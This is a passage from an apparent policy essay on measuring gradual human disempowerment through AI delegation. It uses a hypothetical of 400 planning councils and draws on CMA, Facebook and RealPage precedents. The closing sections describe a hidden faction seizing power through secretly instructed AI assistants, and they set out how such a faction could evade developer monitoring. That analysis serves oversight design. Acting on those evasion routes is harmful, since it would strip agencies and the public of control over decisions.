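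But disagreement is a poor reason not to measure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a fuller version of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, lists more research and data collection among the requirements for preventing the harm. Sceptics should want the figures as much as believers, because they could show that officials are still reading and overruling the assistant.

Competition authorities routinely investigate before they know whether anything is wrong. The CMA can spend up to a year studying a market and another 18 to 24 months investigating it. It compares the market with a "well-functioning market", meaning a realistic one rather than an ideal one, and asks what the market would look like without the suspect feature. It does not treat satisfied customers as proof that the market works well, because general satisfaction can hide particular problems.

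Someone could describe a well-functioning planning system in the same way, and researchers could then check whether officials in real councils have as much control as the description requires.

They would still lack an agreed test of harm. The CMA's test, an adverse effect on competition, is set in statute, and courts have still spent years arguing over its details, while no statute defines an adverse effect on human control. If officials could no longer decide permit applications but residents got fairer decisions in half the time, some people would call it a loss and others an improvement, and better data would not settle the disagreement. This disagreement is enough to justify measuring delegation, but not trying to stop it.

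### Nothing to ban

When a developer bans a fraud network, the fraud stops, at least on that service. If it banned the 400 councils, residents would wait longer for permits and the councils would buy a different assistant. If the councils' planning officers had already retired, the ban would cause the failure that people were worried about.

Both precedents include measures short of a ban. Facebook's task force wanted a range of them, including "friction", or limits that slow a movement down without removing anyone. The company had already capped invitations at 100 per person per day, which helped only somewhat. With Patriot Party, a movement that grew out of Stop the Steal, Facebook closed groups and restricted the other groups that their members then joined in large numbers. Patriot Party never became as big as Stop the Steal, and the task force credited the restrictions. But the two movements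 were rivals and Patriot Party's organisers had trouble recruiting, so it might have stayed small anyway.

The RealPage settlement is closer to what the councils would need, because the government left landlords free to use the software. The Department of Justice lists the main conditions:

- RealPage can't use rivals' confidential data when it recommends a rent, apart from narrow exceptions.
- It can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
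- It can't prevent or discourage a landlord from rejecting a recommendation.
- If the software accepts recommendations automatically, each landlord must set the limits for that individually.
- A monitor checks compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

Under the deal, RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge had approved it by 19 May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It is too soon to know whether tenants will pay less.

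The conditions on overriding and automatic acceptance would apply to planning software almost unchanged. A government could also require each council to decide one application in 20 without the assistant. A council with 2,000 applications a year would decide 100 this way, which may be enough to keep an officer in practice. The requirement should end if officials turn out to add nothing. The CMA's *Update on our approach to market interventions* (2026) says that the remedies it imposes after an investigation will now lapse after a set period unless there is good reason to keep them. The same approach seems sensible here, since the harm may not exist.

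But these remedies are for a government to carry out, and none of them would replace a generation of planning officers. A developer can change its own product, but it might hesitate to do even that, since it earns money from every session. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise assigns much of the work of managing gradual loss of control to the people who integrate AI into society and see that others' needs are met.

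The CMA normally launches a full investigation only if there is a reasonable chance that a suitable remedy will exist, but it makes exceptions where a report with recommendations would be useful in itself. A developer that published good figures on delegation would be in much the same position as the CMA in those exceptional cases, because it would have useful information to share but little power to act on it.

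### Watching people who have done nothing wrong

People can accept that AI companies should look for fraudsters without agreeing to let them study everyone else. A shop that films its customers to catch thieves has no obvious right to use the film to see who is buying too much wine. Suspicion justifies looking closely at a fraud network, but there is no such suspicion when a council, a newspaper or a trade union uses a product as intended.

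There is some reason to worry that tools built for one purpose will spread to others. Inquirer Technology's *FB cracks down on harmful real networks, using playbook against fakes* (2021) reports that Facebook's policy on coordinated social harm applied the strategy its security teams had developed for fake users to real ones. SpaceDaily reported that David Agranovich, Facebook's threat disruption director, said at the time that the company had to be careful to distinguish harmful networks from people campaigning together for social change. A developer looking for aggregate delegation would extend detection further, to people who are neither lying nor breaking rules.

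The usual reply is that developers can measure delegation without identifying anyone. If a developer reports that users accepted the assistant's recommendation unchanged in 70% of planning sessions, readers can't tell which councils those users worked for. Anthropic assures customers that when it uses Clio for research, it looks only at broad patterns and never at what a particular person or customer did.

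This is a strong reply to concerns about publication, but it has two weaknesses. One is that a model has to read the conversations before anyone can count them. Anonymous results will not satisfy people who object to that, and the residents named in a planning file never chose to use the assistant.

The other comes when someone wants to use the figures. If a tenth of councils appear to have stopped checking drafts altogether, the obvious next question is which ones. Anthropic already has a version of Clio whose results authorised staff can link to accounts, so the main obstacle to a developer answering would be its own policy.

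The objection therefore succeeds against examining lawful users account by account, but largely fails against counting them, provided the developer stops at the count. The developer doesn't need to go further for councils, because they are public bodies, residents are entitled to know how they make decisions, and a national inspectorate could visit with legal authority and ask. Nobody has a comparable right to inspect private individuals who let a chatbot choose their insurance or write their letters to relatives, and an anonymous total is probably the most that anyone should have.

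### Between fraud and ordinary delegation

Many real cases would fall somewhere between a fraud ring and 400 independent councils, and three more hypothetical cases illustrate this. In the first, a benefits ministry orders 2,000 caseworkers, each with a separate account, to let an assistant decide claims. In the second, hundreds of agencies buy the same vendor's template without being ordered to. In the third, a faction within a government wants control of several legally independent agencies, so it has their officials replaced with AI assistants and secretly writes the assistants' instructions to favour its allies.

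| | 400 councils | Ministry | Vendor's template | Hidden faction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common controller? | No | Yes, openly | Of the software only | Yes |
| Deception? | No | No | No, if agencies know what the template does | Yes |
| Broken rule? | No | No | Not usually | Almost certainly |
| Rare? | No | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Clear harm? | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Useful to ban? | No | No, caseworkers need it | No, hundreds of agencies need it | Yes |

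Investigators could easily link the ministry's accounts, which share a payer, standing instructions and office hours, but they would learn little because the ministry announced the policy in a circular. The data would become valuable if the ministry's statements were wrong, for example if it told parliament that the assistant decided 5% of claims and the accounts showed 50%. A common controller also helps because one minister can reverse the policy, whereas 400 separate councils would each have to reverse their own.

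The agencies that share a template resemble RealPage's landlords, except that they aren't meant to compete. Their accounts would look extremely similar, nearly all because of the template. More useful questions are what the default settings are, who can change them, and whether the agencies would notice a change. If a vendor quietly adjusted the template so that more claims failed, it would become something close to a controller, even though no agency had agreed to follow it.

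The faction is a case for ordinary misuse detection. Agencies that should have no connection would be sending requests with the same concealed instructions, a linking signal like the shared memory files that exposed the MEK-aligned accounts. Investigators would have someone to identify and a deception to prove, and closing the accounts would interrupt a seizure of power. The precedent is therefore strongest for the danger that a few people end up with nearly all control, which Davidson considers much more likely than everyone losing control together.

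Detection could still fail. A faction with access to government computers might run an open model that no developer monitors, or use an account whose data the developer has agreed not to keep. It could also hide among lawful users. If 400 agencies already send near-identical instructions because they share a vendor, another 30 that send the same text with one extra paragraph will not stand out for their similarity. Investigators would have to notice the extra paragraph, then ask the head of each of those 30 agencies who wrote it.
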